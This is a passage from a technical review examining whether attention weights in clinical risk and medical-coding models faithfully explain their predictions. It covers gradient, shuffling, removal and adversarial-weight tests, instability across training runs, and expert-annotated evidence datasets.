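The vector **h**\* supplies a quarter of the numbers that enter each MuViTaNet decoder but has no complication-specific weight. Its share of the influence could be much larger or smaller than a quarter. If **h**\* added 1.5 to the log-odds in the example for complication A, the estimated risk would rise from 0.54 to 0.84, but the displayed weights would not change.

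Age and region don't appear in the lists of weights either. Pham and colleagues add them only to the visit vectors, so a 30-year-old woman and a 60-year-old woman with identical codes at each visit would have identical weights over codes, even if the model predicted very different risks for them.

The dates of the visits bypass the code weights in the same way, since the filters for each code ignore them.

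### Codes compete for weight

Adding a code to a record lowers the weights of all the others, because the weights have to add up to 1. Under a linear decoder, the other codes' contributions shrink in the same proportion, so the lower weights affect the prediction as well as the display. If a record has only one code, that code always gets a weight of 1, even if it is a vaccination with no bearing on the complication.

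The absence of a code is even harder to show. If the program excludes absent codes, they have a weight of 0 and don't appear on the list, although their absence may be the main reason for a low risk. If the patient in the example did not have the diabetes code, the estimated risk with the coefficients (−1, 3) would be 0.32 instead of 0.54. The screen would list metformin at 0.88 and obesity at 0.12, but it would not show that the absence of the diabetes code had lowered the risk.

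Competition also means that removing a code doesn't simply subtract its contribution, because the remaining weights increase to fill the gap. If *S* is the sum of the contributions, removing code *i* changes the log-odds of a linear decoder by

βᵢ(*S* − *r*ᵢ) / (1 − βᵢ)

Removing metformin raises the log-odds by 0.665 × (0.159 + 1) / 0.335 = 2.30, more than three times the size of its contribution of −0.665. With the coefficients (1, 2), removing it would still raise the log-odds, by 0.58, even though its contribution would be positive. By this formula, removing a code raises the log-odds whenever the code's value is below the weighted average of the values in the record. This may be what happened in the metformin case.

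Even the sign of a contribution depends on the comparison. Since the weights add up to 1, adding 1 to every value and subtracting 1 from the decoder's constant leaves every prediction the same, but changes metformin's contribution from −0.665 to 0. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in models that predict a continuous score by choosing a reference value, such as a clinical cut-off, and explaining why the prediction is above or below it. An explanation of a patient's risk also needs a stated comparison, such as the average patient or the same record without the code.

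### Weights vary between training runs

Different weights can give the same prediction, so training a model twice can produce similar accuracy but different explanations. One run might depend on the diabetes code and the next on metformin.

When Madhyastha and Jain retrained their text classifiers, the runs disagreed on about half of the most important items. The differences in attention were especially large on clinical notes about diabetes. Explanations based on gradients also varied, as did those from LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, so switching to either method would not have solved the problem. Averaging the model's parameters over the course of training helped more, and in one example it reduced the divergence between the attention weights of different runs by about 60%. With averaging, however, the accuracy of one type of classifier on the diabetes notes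 fell from 87.4% to 85.9%.

Attention can also be unstable within a single training run. *ASMIL* (2026) reports that pathology models' attention over the same slide keeps oscillating from one pass through the training data to the next. The explanation may therefore depend on when the developer stopped training.

Studies of cancer biology have found similar problems. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* describes 50 retrained versions of the P-NET network. Such retrained versions can reach similar accuracy with different importance scores. The random start has no biological meaning, so there is no reason to prefer one version's scores to another's. In *Interpretable high-order knowledge graph neural network for predicting synthetic lethality*, a model's attention weights for one pair of genes changed across three random starts, but a single pair is weak evidence.

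Correlated inputs may make some instability unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are correlated, as diabetes and metformin are. The theorem doesn't cover attention weights, and the paper's experiment on attention is preliminary. The experiment used ten variants of a language model, each with small random changes to its attention parameters. The variants' rankings of the words in a sentence had an average correlation of 0.64.

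The predicted risks can also change when a model is retrained. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) reports that, on GUSTO-I, a dataset from a trial of heart-attack treatments, individual patients' risks varied more between retrained neural networks than between retrained logistic regressions. Anyone who compares explanations across runs should compare the predictions as well, since a different explanation may be appropriate if the risk has changed.

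Wen and colleagues' results were much more stable, with their rank correlation changing by only 0.02 on average between random starts. But that figure describes a whole dataset, and a clinician sees the weights for one patient. None of these experiments measured attention over coded records, so a developer would need to retrain the complication model several times to find out how much its weights vary.

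### When weights come close to contributions

Multiplying weights by values gives exact contributions if the model has one attention layer and a linear decoder, each code's vector depends on that code alone, and the codes affect the prediction only through their weighted average. If every code also had the same value *r*, the weights alone would be proportional to the contributions. But the contributions would then add up to *r* whatever the weights were, so attention would have no effect on the prediction. When the values differ, as they do in a useful model, the weights still rank the codes correctly if all the values are positive and the larger weights go to codes with larger values.

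Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues give two examples from pathology. In a model with a single attention layer over separately encoded patches, the attention map for a breast cancer slide highlighted much the same tissue as the better explanation methods, but did not distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. In a transformer, which mixes information between patches, the map for a kidney cancer slide highlighted considerably different tissue from those methods. In both settings, however, the attention maps for many slides were no more faithful than random ones.

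By these criteria, MuViTaNet's weights over codes should be more trustworthy than its weights over visits, because a code's vector depends only on that code's history, while a visit's vector also includes information from other visits, age and region. This is an inference from the design that Pham and colleagues did not test. The code weights still have no sign, and they feed the same nonlinear decoder as **h**\*, so they are at best a rough guide to which codes to examine further.

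### A contribution is not a cause

Pham and colleagues suggest that interpreting MuViTaNet's predictions can help clinicians "discover the underlying mechanism triggering the onset" of a complication. Even exact contributions could not reveal that mechanism, because they come from associations in the data, as the asthma rule did.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 women are obese, and that heart failure develops in 20% of them and 5% of the others. Half of the obese women and 5% of the others have had a sleep study, which has no effect on the heart. Heart failure then develops in 16% of the women who had a sleep study and 7% of those who did not. If the records omitted obesity, an accurate model would give the sleep study a positive contribution. That contribution would correctly describe how the model makes its prediction, but cancelling the sleep studies would not prevent any heart failure.

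Image models can make the same kind of mistake. *CAR-MIL* (2026) warns that attention may focus on regions with only a spurious link to the outcome, and Hense and colleagues mention that pathology models can learn differences in staining instead of disease.

*DeepExoMir*, which presents a model of how small RNA molecules find their targets, reports that the model's attention weights were highest around the part of the molecule already known to be important for binding. The paper treats this only as a check that the model is consistent with established biology, and states that attention weights alone do not establish a mechanism. Developers of complication models could make the same limited claim when their highest-ranked codes include established risk factors. To learn whether treating one of those factors prevents the complication, they would need a randomised trial or a study designed to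 estimate causal effects.

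## How to test whether the weights are faithful

Only measurement can show how much a model's attention weights differ from the inputs' contributions to its prediction, because the model's design can show only that they might differ. Some tests compare the weights with another measure of importance. Others change the weights or the patient's record and run the model again. Most of these tests come from a dispute that began in 2019 over models of text, so the early results are about words in documents rather than codes in a patient's record.

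### Comparing the weights with gradients

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights are faithful, the output should be most sensitive to the items with the largest weights. They measured sensitivity with the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an item's input changes. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the attention weights for a document and hold them fixed.
2. Compute the size of the gradient for every word, ignoring its sign.
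3. Compare the two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders.
4. Repeat this for every test document and average the results.

Identical rankings give a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings give a τ near 0. If τ is 0.4, the rankings agree on 70% of the pairs and disagree on 30%. In a leave-one-out version of the test, Jain and Wallace deleted each word in turn and ranked the words by how much the output changed, rather than by the gradient.

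Their main model combined a bidirectional recurrent encoder with a small scoring network, much like MuViTaNet's attention over visits. In two of the tasks, it read hospital discharge summaries to identify patients with diabetes or to tell acute from chronic anaemia. On these tasks, τ between weights and gradients ranged from 0.38 to 0.47, and leave-one-out gave similar figures. With an encoder that processed each word separately, τ rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. That is mildly encouraging for MuViTaNet's weights over codes, since each code's vector depends only on that code's history.

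A low τ doesn't prove that the weights are wrong. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not a perfect measure of importance either, although gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. Also, τ counts every pair of words, including hundreds of irrelevant ones, while a clinician sees only the top few items.

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, proposed a measure that is closer to how people use a ranked list. The measure is how far down the attention ranking a reader must go to reach the item with the most influence on the prediction. In the metformin case, a reader would need two steps to reach diabetes, the more influential of the two codes that Pham and colleagues removed.

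A high τ can also mislead. In the invented example with the decoder coefficients (−1, 3), removing metformin, diabetes and obesity changes the log-odds by +2.30, −0.92 and −0.08 respectively. The absolute values of these changes have the same order as the attention weights, so τ is 1, even though removing metformin raises the log-odds and removing either of the other two lowers them.

### Shuffling, replacing and removing weights

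A more direct test is to change the weights and see whether the prediction changes. Jain and Wallace kept each document's encoded vectors, shuffled the weights among them 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many documents, shuffling barely changed the prediction even though one word had a large weight. The main exception was the discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, where a few words were almost enough to determine the diagnosis. Moving the weight away from those words changed the output considerably.

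Shuffling the weights can leave the prediction almost unchanged because the vectors resemble each other, as they may after a recurrent encoder has spread information between them. In that case, the small change shows that the weights don't identify particular words, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the document's content.

The effect also depends on the task. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) reports that shuffling the weights reduced performance only a little in classifying single texts, but much more in tasks with pairs of texts and in generating text. Complication-specific attention is more like single-text classification, because the stroke network scores only the patient's record and isn't given a question that varies between patients. Reassuring results from text generation tasks such as translation may therefore not apply to it.

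In their best-known test, Jain and Wallace used an optimiser to find, for each document, weights as different as possible from the original ones that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. For many documents, the divergence was close to this maximum. In one negative film review, the original model gave a large weight to the word "waste". The alternative weights concentrated on "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review was still 0.01.

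*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested weights by removing them instead of moving them. Serrano and Smith set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. They then did the same with a random weight. In 84% to 90% of cases across four datasets of reviews and questions, neither removal changed the predicted class.

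Serrano and Smith also removed weights one at a time until the predicted class changed. Removing the largest weights first usually changed the class sooner than removing them in a random order. But for 10 of their 16 models that mixed context between items, ranking by gradient found a smaller set of decisive items than ranking by weight in more than half of the texts. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance. Their test avoids creating an unrealistic document, but it starts after the encoder, so it measures the importance of the encoded vectors, not the original items.

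A similar test needs a fair comparison. *CVTA* (2026), which describes a model of irregular time series, masks the three variables with the largest weights and, separately, the three with the smallest. Masking the three with the smallest weights barely changed the model's error, which the paper presents as evidence that the weights are faithful. But if those weights were already close to zero, masking those variables could hardly change a weighted average, whether or not attention was faithful. Prediction error is also an indirect measure, since predictions can change without becoming less accurate on average.

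### What the alternative weights prove

Jain and Wallace concluded from their search that if attention to "waste" and attention to "was" lead to the same prediction, the two are equally plausible explanations, and showing a reader one of them as the reason is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that an alternative doesn't refute the original, because a prediction can have more than one adequate explanation. People who use attention need only claim that it provides one of them.

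Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to changing the weights after training. The scoring network learns together with the rest of the model, so weights from a separate search are not weights that the model would compute. The search also has a lot of freedom, because it can adjust 179 weights, one for each word in an average film review, to match a single output. It runs separately for each review, and there is no requirement to show that one trained model could produce all the alternative weights.

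Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results and proposed four tests of their own. The simplest replaces attention with equal weights and retrains the model. They compared models by F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. With equal weights, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. We can therefore learn little about attention by shuffling the weights on the news articles, because the model didn't need attention to classify them.

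Another test is to retrain the model with different random starts and measure how much the weights normally vary. For patients without diabetes, the weights already differed considerably between runs, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less remarkable.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a whole second model, the adversary, to give the same predictions as the first with different weights. Its loss is

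difference in predictions − λ × difference in weights

A larger λ pushes the weights further apart. On the diabetes task, the adversary reached an average divergence of 0.41 with no loss in F1 score. At a divergence of 0.65, its F1 score fell to 0.690. So one consistent model can have quite different weights and be just as accurate, but the separate searches, which found near-maximal differences, exaggerate how freely the weights can vary.

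The last test asks whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter inserted them as fixed weights into a simpler network that processes each word separately, and then trained that network. The table shows its F1 scores:

| Source of the fixed weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| None (the simple network learned its own) | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
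| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The original weights contain information about which words are relevant, and on two of these tasks the adversary's weights contain much less. The diabetes comparison is somewhat unfair to the adversary, because Wiegreffe and Pinter used the version whose own F1 score had fallen to 0.690. The film-review adversary is a better test because it was as accurate as the original model, yet its weights were a poor guide for the simple network. For anaemia, the adversary's weights were as useful as the original ones.

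However, this test measures whether the weights mark words that are useful for the task, not whether the weights are faithful. A model could give a large weight to a generally informative word and still base a particular prediction on something else. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their trained adversaries are a reason for caution for anyone who expects attention to provide the one true explanation.

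Jain and Wallace showed that different sets of weights can be compatible with the same prediction, and that in recurrent models the weights agree only loosely with other measures of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights are far from arbitrary and that some of the evidence against them was too easy to produce. Wen and colleagues later trained adversaries too, and found that the altered weights still followed the amount of information in the encoded vectors. This supports the view that several sets of weights can each be informative, which is less reassuring for a clinician who sees only one set on the screen.

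### The replication on clinical notes

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the tests on five medical predictions. Three used intensive care notes to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 conditions a patient had. The other two, one for hip patients and one for knee patients, used the records of 7,174 patients who had joint surgery at Massachusetts General Hospital to predict readmission within 30 days because of a surgical complication.

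Jain and colleagues also tried replacing the learned weights with fixed ones. They fitted a logistic regression to the words in the notes, took the size of each word's coefficient without its sign, and turned these sizes into weights with a softmax. They used the fixed weights in two ways, either inserting them into a trained model when it made predictions or training a new model with them from the start. These are the AUROCs:

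| Prediction | Logistic regression | Recurrent network without attention | With learned attention | Fixed weights inserted after training | Trained with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee surgery complication | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hip surgery complication | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
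| 25 conditions | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Attention raised the AUROC of the recurrent network by 0.08 to 0.13, or about 0.10 on average, but this only brought it level with logistic regression. A hospital could have used logistic regression for the same accuracy, and its coefficients show which words raise the risk and which lower it. The surgical test sets contained only 75 hip patients and 48 knee patients with complications, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between the models mean little for those patients.

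For the recurrent encoders, the average τ between weights and gradients ranged from 0.24, for hip surgery patients without a complication, to 0.49, for knee surgery patients with one. For simple projection encoders, which process each word separately, τ ranged from 0.55 to 0.89.

In most cases, very different weights left the predictions almost unchanged. For one patient in intensive care, the search moved much of the attention to other words in the notes, but the output rose only from 0.694 to 0.699. Jain and colleagues concluded that treating the weights as explanations for predictions from clinical notes is unwarranted.

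The results with fixed weights show only that learned attention was not necessary for accuracy, since models trained with those weights predicted about equally well. But the models trained with learned attention evidently made some use of their own weights, because substituting the fixed weights after training lowered the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.58 to 0.48 for the 25 conditions and from 0.47 to 0.41 for death within a year.

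This replication is the closest of the 2019 experiments to complication prediction, but it is limited evidence about models like MuViTaNet. The notes averaged between about 2,600 and 3,900 words. That is far more items than most coded records contain, so there were many more ways to spread the weights. The model of 25 conditions used one set of weights for all of them, so the study couldn't test whether separate weights for each condition are more faithful.

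### Removing items from the record

Clinicians usually want to know what would happen to the estimate if the record were different, which requires changing the record itself. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of benchmarks for explanations of text models, proposed two measures for this. Let *R* be the items that an explanation calls important, and let *p* be the model's probability for the outcome it predicted from the full record:

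comprehensiveness = *p*(full record) − *p*(record without *R*)

sufficiency = *p*(full record) − *p*(only *R*)

High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depended on the items, and low sufficiency means that the items alone are enough to support it. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) points out that sufficiency can be negative, which means that the model is more confident with only the important items than with the full input.

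The invented patient can serve as an example again. With the decoder coefficients (−1, 3), the estimated risk from the full record is 0.54. Removing each code, and then keeping each code alone, gives these results:

| Code | Attention weight | Risk without it | Comprehensiveness | Risk with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | 0.665 | 0.92 | −0.38 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Diabetes | 0.245 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.95 | −0.41 |
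| Obesity | 0.090 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.73 | −0.19 |

An explanation that named only the code with the largest weight would name metformin, which does worst on both measures, rather than diabetes, which does best. Here the tests detect that the weights lack a sign, which a comparison of absolute effects would miss.

The sign can be confusing when the risk is low, because the model then predicts that the patient will not develop the complication. In the hypertension case, the estimated risk was 0.23, so the model gave a probability of 0.77 to no hypertension. Removing metformin lowered that probability by 0.10, which supports metformin as an explanation of the prediction. A screen headed "reasons for hypertension risk" would need the opposite sign. Most patients have a low risk of most complications, so developers should decide in advance which outcome they are explaining.

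Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also rank inputs differently. Suppose a record contains diabetes, metformin and a heart murmur, and the model estimates a risk of 0.80. Diabetes and metformin are interchangeable to the model, so removing either one lowers the risk only to 0.78, while either one alone gives 0.60. Removing the murmur lowers the risk to 0.60, and the murmur alone gives 0.30. The murmur therefore ranks higher on comprehensiveness (a drop of 0.20, against 0.02 for diabetes), but diabetes ranks higher on sufficiency, where a smaller drop is better (0.20, against 0.50 for the murmur).

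Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals can occur between these two measures and a third. They argue that the choice of measure must depend on what the explanation is meant to show. A clinician needs comprehensiveness to learn whether the estimate would fall without a given code, and sufficiency to learn whether a short list of codes is enough to account for the estimate.

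### When the edited record is unrealistic

Removing items can produce a record unlike any in the model's training data. Few patients take insulin without a diabetes diagnosis, and even fewer have a history of only one metformin prescription. The model's output for such a record may reflect how unusual the combination is more than how important the missing codes are. This problem especially affects sufficiency tests because they remove almost the entire record.

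In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (November 2026), Yeo, Kang and colleagues show how much the method of removal matters. They tested explanations of models that predict death, readmission and long stays from the first 48 hours in intensive care. They removed measurements by deleting them, by replacing them with the median for all patients, and by replacing them with the same patient's nearest other value of that variable. They consider the last method the most realistic.

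The table compares attention with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Each figure is the comprehensiveness averaged over different amounts of removal, for four models that have attention:

| Model | Deleted: attention | Deleted: integrated gradients | Median: attention | Median: integrated gradients | Nearest value: attention | Nearest value: integrated gradients |
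|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.191 | 0.112 | 0.085 | 0.100 | 0.053 | 0.060 |
| Pretrained transformer | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.033 | 0.086 | 0.019 | 0.051 |
| HyMaTE | 0.143 | 0.066 | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| STraTS | 0.038 | 0.095 | 0.019 | 0.106 | 0.016 | 0.067 |

When Yeo and colleagues deleted measurements, attention did better than integrated gradients on three of the four models. When they replaced the measurements with medians, attention did worse on all four, and when they used nearest values, it at best matched integrated gradients. A developer who ran only one of these tests could therefore reach a different conclusion about which method was more faithful, depending on the test.

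Attention usually did much better than choosing measurements at random, which scored at most 0.009 with deletion and 0.007 with nearest values. So the weights contain information about what these models use. But for STraTS with medians, attention did worse than random choice, scoring 0.019 compared with 0.025.

The pretrained transformer's results show why developers should report both measures. When it predicted death in one of the two databases, removing the tenth of the measurements with the largest weights changed the output by 0.012, compared with 0.002 for a random tenth, so attention narrowly passed that test. But when the model kept only that tenth, the sufficiency score was 0.250, far worse than the 0.051 for a random tenth. The measurements that received the most attention had some effect on the prediction but were not enough to support it on their own.

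Codes are either present or absent, so a developer of a model like MuViTaNet can't replace them with a median. The developer could instead remove related codes together, such as a diabetes code and the codes for diabetes drugs, or replace them with the corresponding codes from a similar patient. Either way, the developer needs random removals for comparison.

### Where the dispute stands

By 2026, researchers increasingly treated faithfulness as something to establish separately for each model and task. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), a study of fake-speech detection, says that Wiegreffe and Pinter refined Jain and Wallace's claim without overturning it. In the study's own experiment, attention weights correlated with the effect of removing each source of information for replayed recordings (0.62), but not reliably for synthetic speech (−0.28).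 The weights were numerically stable in both settings, so stability is not evidence of faithfulness. A developer who retrains a complication model and gets the same ranked list still has to test whether the predictions depend on it.

Reviews and new experiments also increasingly emphasize intervention, a deliberate change to the model or its input. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that examining weights without intervention can't establish what caused an output. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), which extends such tests to language models that generate text, still calls the question contested.

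Many developers cite both sides of the debate and add a removal test. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), for example, defends attention as a partial explanation of predictions about which laws apply to a court case, then checks how those predictions change without the sentences that received the most attention. This approach is reasonable as long as the developers also remove random sentences for comparison.

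Attention also has support in medicine. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) calls it efficient and effective "when leveraged properly", and finds several competing methods too unreliable to trust.

Training can also affect whether attention is faithful. Zhong and colleagues found that on one of their tasks, ordinary attention missed the words their model relied on, but attention trained on words marked by people was faithful. *CAMAL* (2026) reports a similar improvement for images after training attention on regions known to be relevant. Given these results, testing the particular model is more useful than judging attention in general.

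### Swapping weights between complications

These tests can each examine one complication at a time, but none shows whether the weights for stroke are specific to stroke. Even if the stroke and heart-failure lists both pass a removal test, the stroke estimate might depend just as much on the codes in the heart-failure list.

A developer can test this by giving one complication the weights of another. For stroke and heart failure in MuViTaNet, the procedure would be:

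1. Run the model on a test patient and save both sets of weights.
2. Recompute the averages over codes and visits for stroke, using the heart-failure weights.
3. Pass these averages to the stroke decoder, with **h**\* unchanged.
4. Record the change in the log-odds of stroke, and repeat for all test patients.

In the first invented example, where complications A and B have the same decoder, giving A the weights of B would raise A's estimated risk from 0.33 to 0.46. Repeating this swap for every pair of complications in MuViTaNet gives a six-by-six grid of decoders and sets of weights, with an AUROC and a typical change in log-odds in each cell.

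Nobody appears to have published this test for a clinical multi-task model, so it is a proposal. The closest published experiment is in *The Standardization Trap* (2026), a study of models that predict missing labels in tables. In that experiment, attention scores saved from a run with one set of labels are inserted into a run with another, to see how much they contribute to the prediction. *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) is less closely related. It examines whether different parts of a language model's attention specialise in different tasks. Training the most important parts further made them more specialised and raised average performance by 0.76%.

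Swapping a patient's stroke and heart-failure weights can't change much if the two sets are nearly identical, so the developer should report how much they differ alongside the change in risk. The developer should also try equal weights. If even those leave the stroke estimate unchanged, the decoder may be getting most of its information from **h**\*, and no set of attention weights explains much. Using stroke weights from a retrained copy of the model would show how large a change to expect from chance in training.

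If the two sets differ clearly but the estimates barely change, the screen should not present the lists as separate reasons for each complication. If the estimates do change and the ranking of patients gets worse, the decoder depends on its own weights. Even then, some highly weighted codes may not be reasons for the estimate, and the test does not show whether a code raised the risk.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to altered weights also applies here. The stroke decoder was trained only on averages made with stroke weights, so it may do badly with other averages only because it wasn't trained on them. To check this, the developer can freeze the encoders and the heart-failure weights, and retrain only the stroke decoder. If the AUROC for stroke returns to its original level, the heart-failure weights work just as well for stroke, and the earlier drop came from the mismatch. If it stays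 lower, the stroke weights capture information in the record that the heart-failure weights don't.

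## What per-diagnosis attention shows in medical coding

Medical coding provides the most evidence about diagnosis-specific attention weights. Hospital coders read the notes from a patient's stay and assign the ICD codes that insurers require for billing. Models that automate this task typically use one text encoder and a separate set of attention weights for each code. *Beyond Label Attention* (2024) describes variants of this design as the most common. Complication-specific attention uses the same design, with six complications instead of potentially thousands of codes. Coding is easier to study because an expert can usually mark the words that justify a code, and researchers can compare those words with the attention weights.

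### CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD

*Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach et al., 2018) introduced CAML (Convolutional Attention for Multi-Label classification). The model predicts which of 8,922 codes apply to a discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. The summaries come from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive care records, and average about 1,500 words and 16 codes.

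CAML's encoder slides 50 filters, each ten words wide, over the text and produces a vector **h**ₙ of 50 numbers for each position *n*. Each code *k* has one learned query vector **q**ₖ, which sets the code's attention weights αₖₙ over the positions. Each code also has a linear decoder with coefficients **w**ₖ and a constant.

Each code therefore needs only 101 parameters of its own: 50 for the query, 50 for the decoder and one constant. With a separate scoring network of 66,000 parameters for each code, the model would need almost 600 million parameters for attention alone. Because the decoder is linear, multiplying each attention weight by its vector's value, **w**ₖ · **h**ₙ, would give the exact contribution of each encoded position, but Mullenbach and colleagues used only the attention weights as explanations.

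Two later models, LAAT (2020) and PLM-ICD (2022), kept this structure but changed the encoder and the scoring function. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, describe the differences:

| Model | Encoder | Score of position *n* for code *k* |
|---|---|---|
| CAML | Filters over neighbouring words | **q**ₖ · **h**ₙ |
| LAAT | Bidirectional recurrent network | **q**ₖ · tanh(**Wh**ₙ) |
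| PLM-ICD | Transformer pretrained on biomedical and clinical text | **q**ₖ · tanh(**Wh**ₙ) |

All codes share the matrix **W**, which makes the score a nonlinear function of the vector. In CAML, each vector contains information from only ten words. In LAAT and PLM-ICD, it can also contain information from distant parts of the summary, so a weight on one word may reflect text elsewhere in the summary. MuViTaNet's weight on one visit has the same problem.

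Separate weights improved accuracy when there were thousands of codes. Mullenbach and colleagues compared CAML with a convolutional network that used one max-pooled text vector for all codes. On the full set of codes, CAML's F1 score was 0.539, against 0.419 for the other network. On the 50 most common codes, CAML scored 0.614 and the other network 0.625. Mullenbach and colleagues suggest that CAML's settings, which they had tuned on the full set, didn't suit the smaller dataset. Still, based on this result, a developer with only six complications has little reason to expect separate weights to make predictions more accurate.

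### One physician's ratings

To evaluate CAML's explanations, Mullenbach and colleagues randomly sampled 100 codes that it had predicted. For each code, four methods each selected the most important four-word sequence in the summary, and the researchers added five words on either side. CAML's method chose the sequence with the largest attention weight. The second chose the sequence most similar to the code's official description, the third used the coefficients of a logistic regression, and the fourth used the max-pooling network.

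A physician read the snippets without knowing which method had produced them. The physician selected every snippet that adequately explained the code, and could mark especially good ones as "highly informative". These are the counts out of 100:

| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
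| Max-pooling network | 36 | 13 |

The first column appears to include the second. For "systolic heart failure, unspecified", the physician rejected CAML's snippet about leaking heart valves. The physician rated the logistic regression's snippet, which mentioned systolic dysfunction on a recent echocardiogram, as highly informative.

CAML's attention and the code descriptions did about equally well, since a difference of two in 100 could easily be chance. The comparison slightly favored the description method because Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases in which no sequence resembled the description, about 12% of the test set. But the description method doesn't use CAML, so it would select the same snippet whatever the model's prediction depended on, and the physician still found it as convincing as attention. The ratings therefore can't show whether CAML's weights are faithful.

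Even as a measure of plausibility, the ratings are uncertain. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, tried to reproduce them, but the surviving data did not show which method had produced which snippet. They therefore rebuilt the methods and assigned each one the snippet it weighted most. On the 99 codes they could use, CAML's count rose to 54 while the description method's stayed at 48, which put CAML ahead. A classifier they trained to imitate the physician's judgements was correct for only 67% of held-out snippets.

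Because there was only one physician reader, we also can't tell how far another would have agreed. *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (2022) describes a broader test, in which people with and without coding expertise judged explanations that included sentences chosen by attention. In the companion paper *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, Kim and Deng (2022) concluded that hospitals still needed professional coders to use such a system, even though its codes were more accurate than those of human coders.

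### Evidence marked by experts

Datasets of marked evidence let researchers compare new methods without asking a physician each time. *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first public dataset of this kind for medical coding. Professional coders marked 3,934 passages in the charts of 302 hospital stays. A second team coded 52 of the same stays for doctors' fees and marked 5,563 passages.

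The hospital team marked only enough text to justify each code, while the second team tried to mark all the evidence. If a summary mentions hypertension four times, the hospital team may have marked only the first mention, so a model that highlights the third can appear wrong. To reduce this problem, Cheng and colleagues also calculated position-independent scores, which count a word as correct wherever it appears in the document. These scores can be too high, since "hr" might mean "hour" in one place and "heart rate" in another.

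The experts often disagreed at first. The two hospital coders had an agreement score of 0.53 and the two fee coders had 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Many differences arose because they had marked the same evidence in different places. After discussion, both teams scored at least 0.96.

*Code Like Humans* (2025) points out that such data remain scarce. Li and colleagues added a second dataset, RD-IV-10, which contains 5,391 annotations in 150 discharge summaries from the newer MIMIC-IV database. Medically trained annotators saw the hospital's codes and marked the text that supported them. They marked about 36 passages per summary, compared with 14 in MDACE, and the passages were longer. They found no support for some codes, mostly because of errors in the original coding.

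One annotator marked all 150 summaries, and another checked some of the codes in 13 of them. Scoring one person's annotations against the other's gave an F1 of 53 out of 100 for individual words. A model should therefore not be expected to score near 100.

### Keeping and removing the most attended words

Li and colleagues tested the faithfulness of CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD by keeping only the most attended tokens (words or pieces of words), which measures sufficiency, or by removing them, which measures comprehensiveness. They measured the relative fall in precision, the share of a model's top-ranked codes that were correct, rather than the change in its probabilities. They used the top five codes when the models predicted the 50 most common codes and the top eight when the models predicted the full set.

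PLM-ICD had the best sufficiency. With only 200 tokens, or 11–16% of the text, its precision fell by 10% on the 50 most common codes and by 25% on the full set. These falls are relative, so a 25% fall would take a precision of 0.80 to 0.60. The selected tokens held much but not all of the necessary information.

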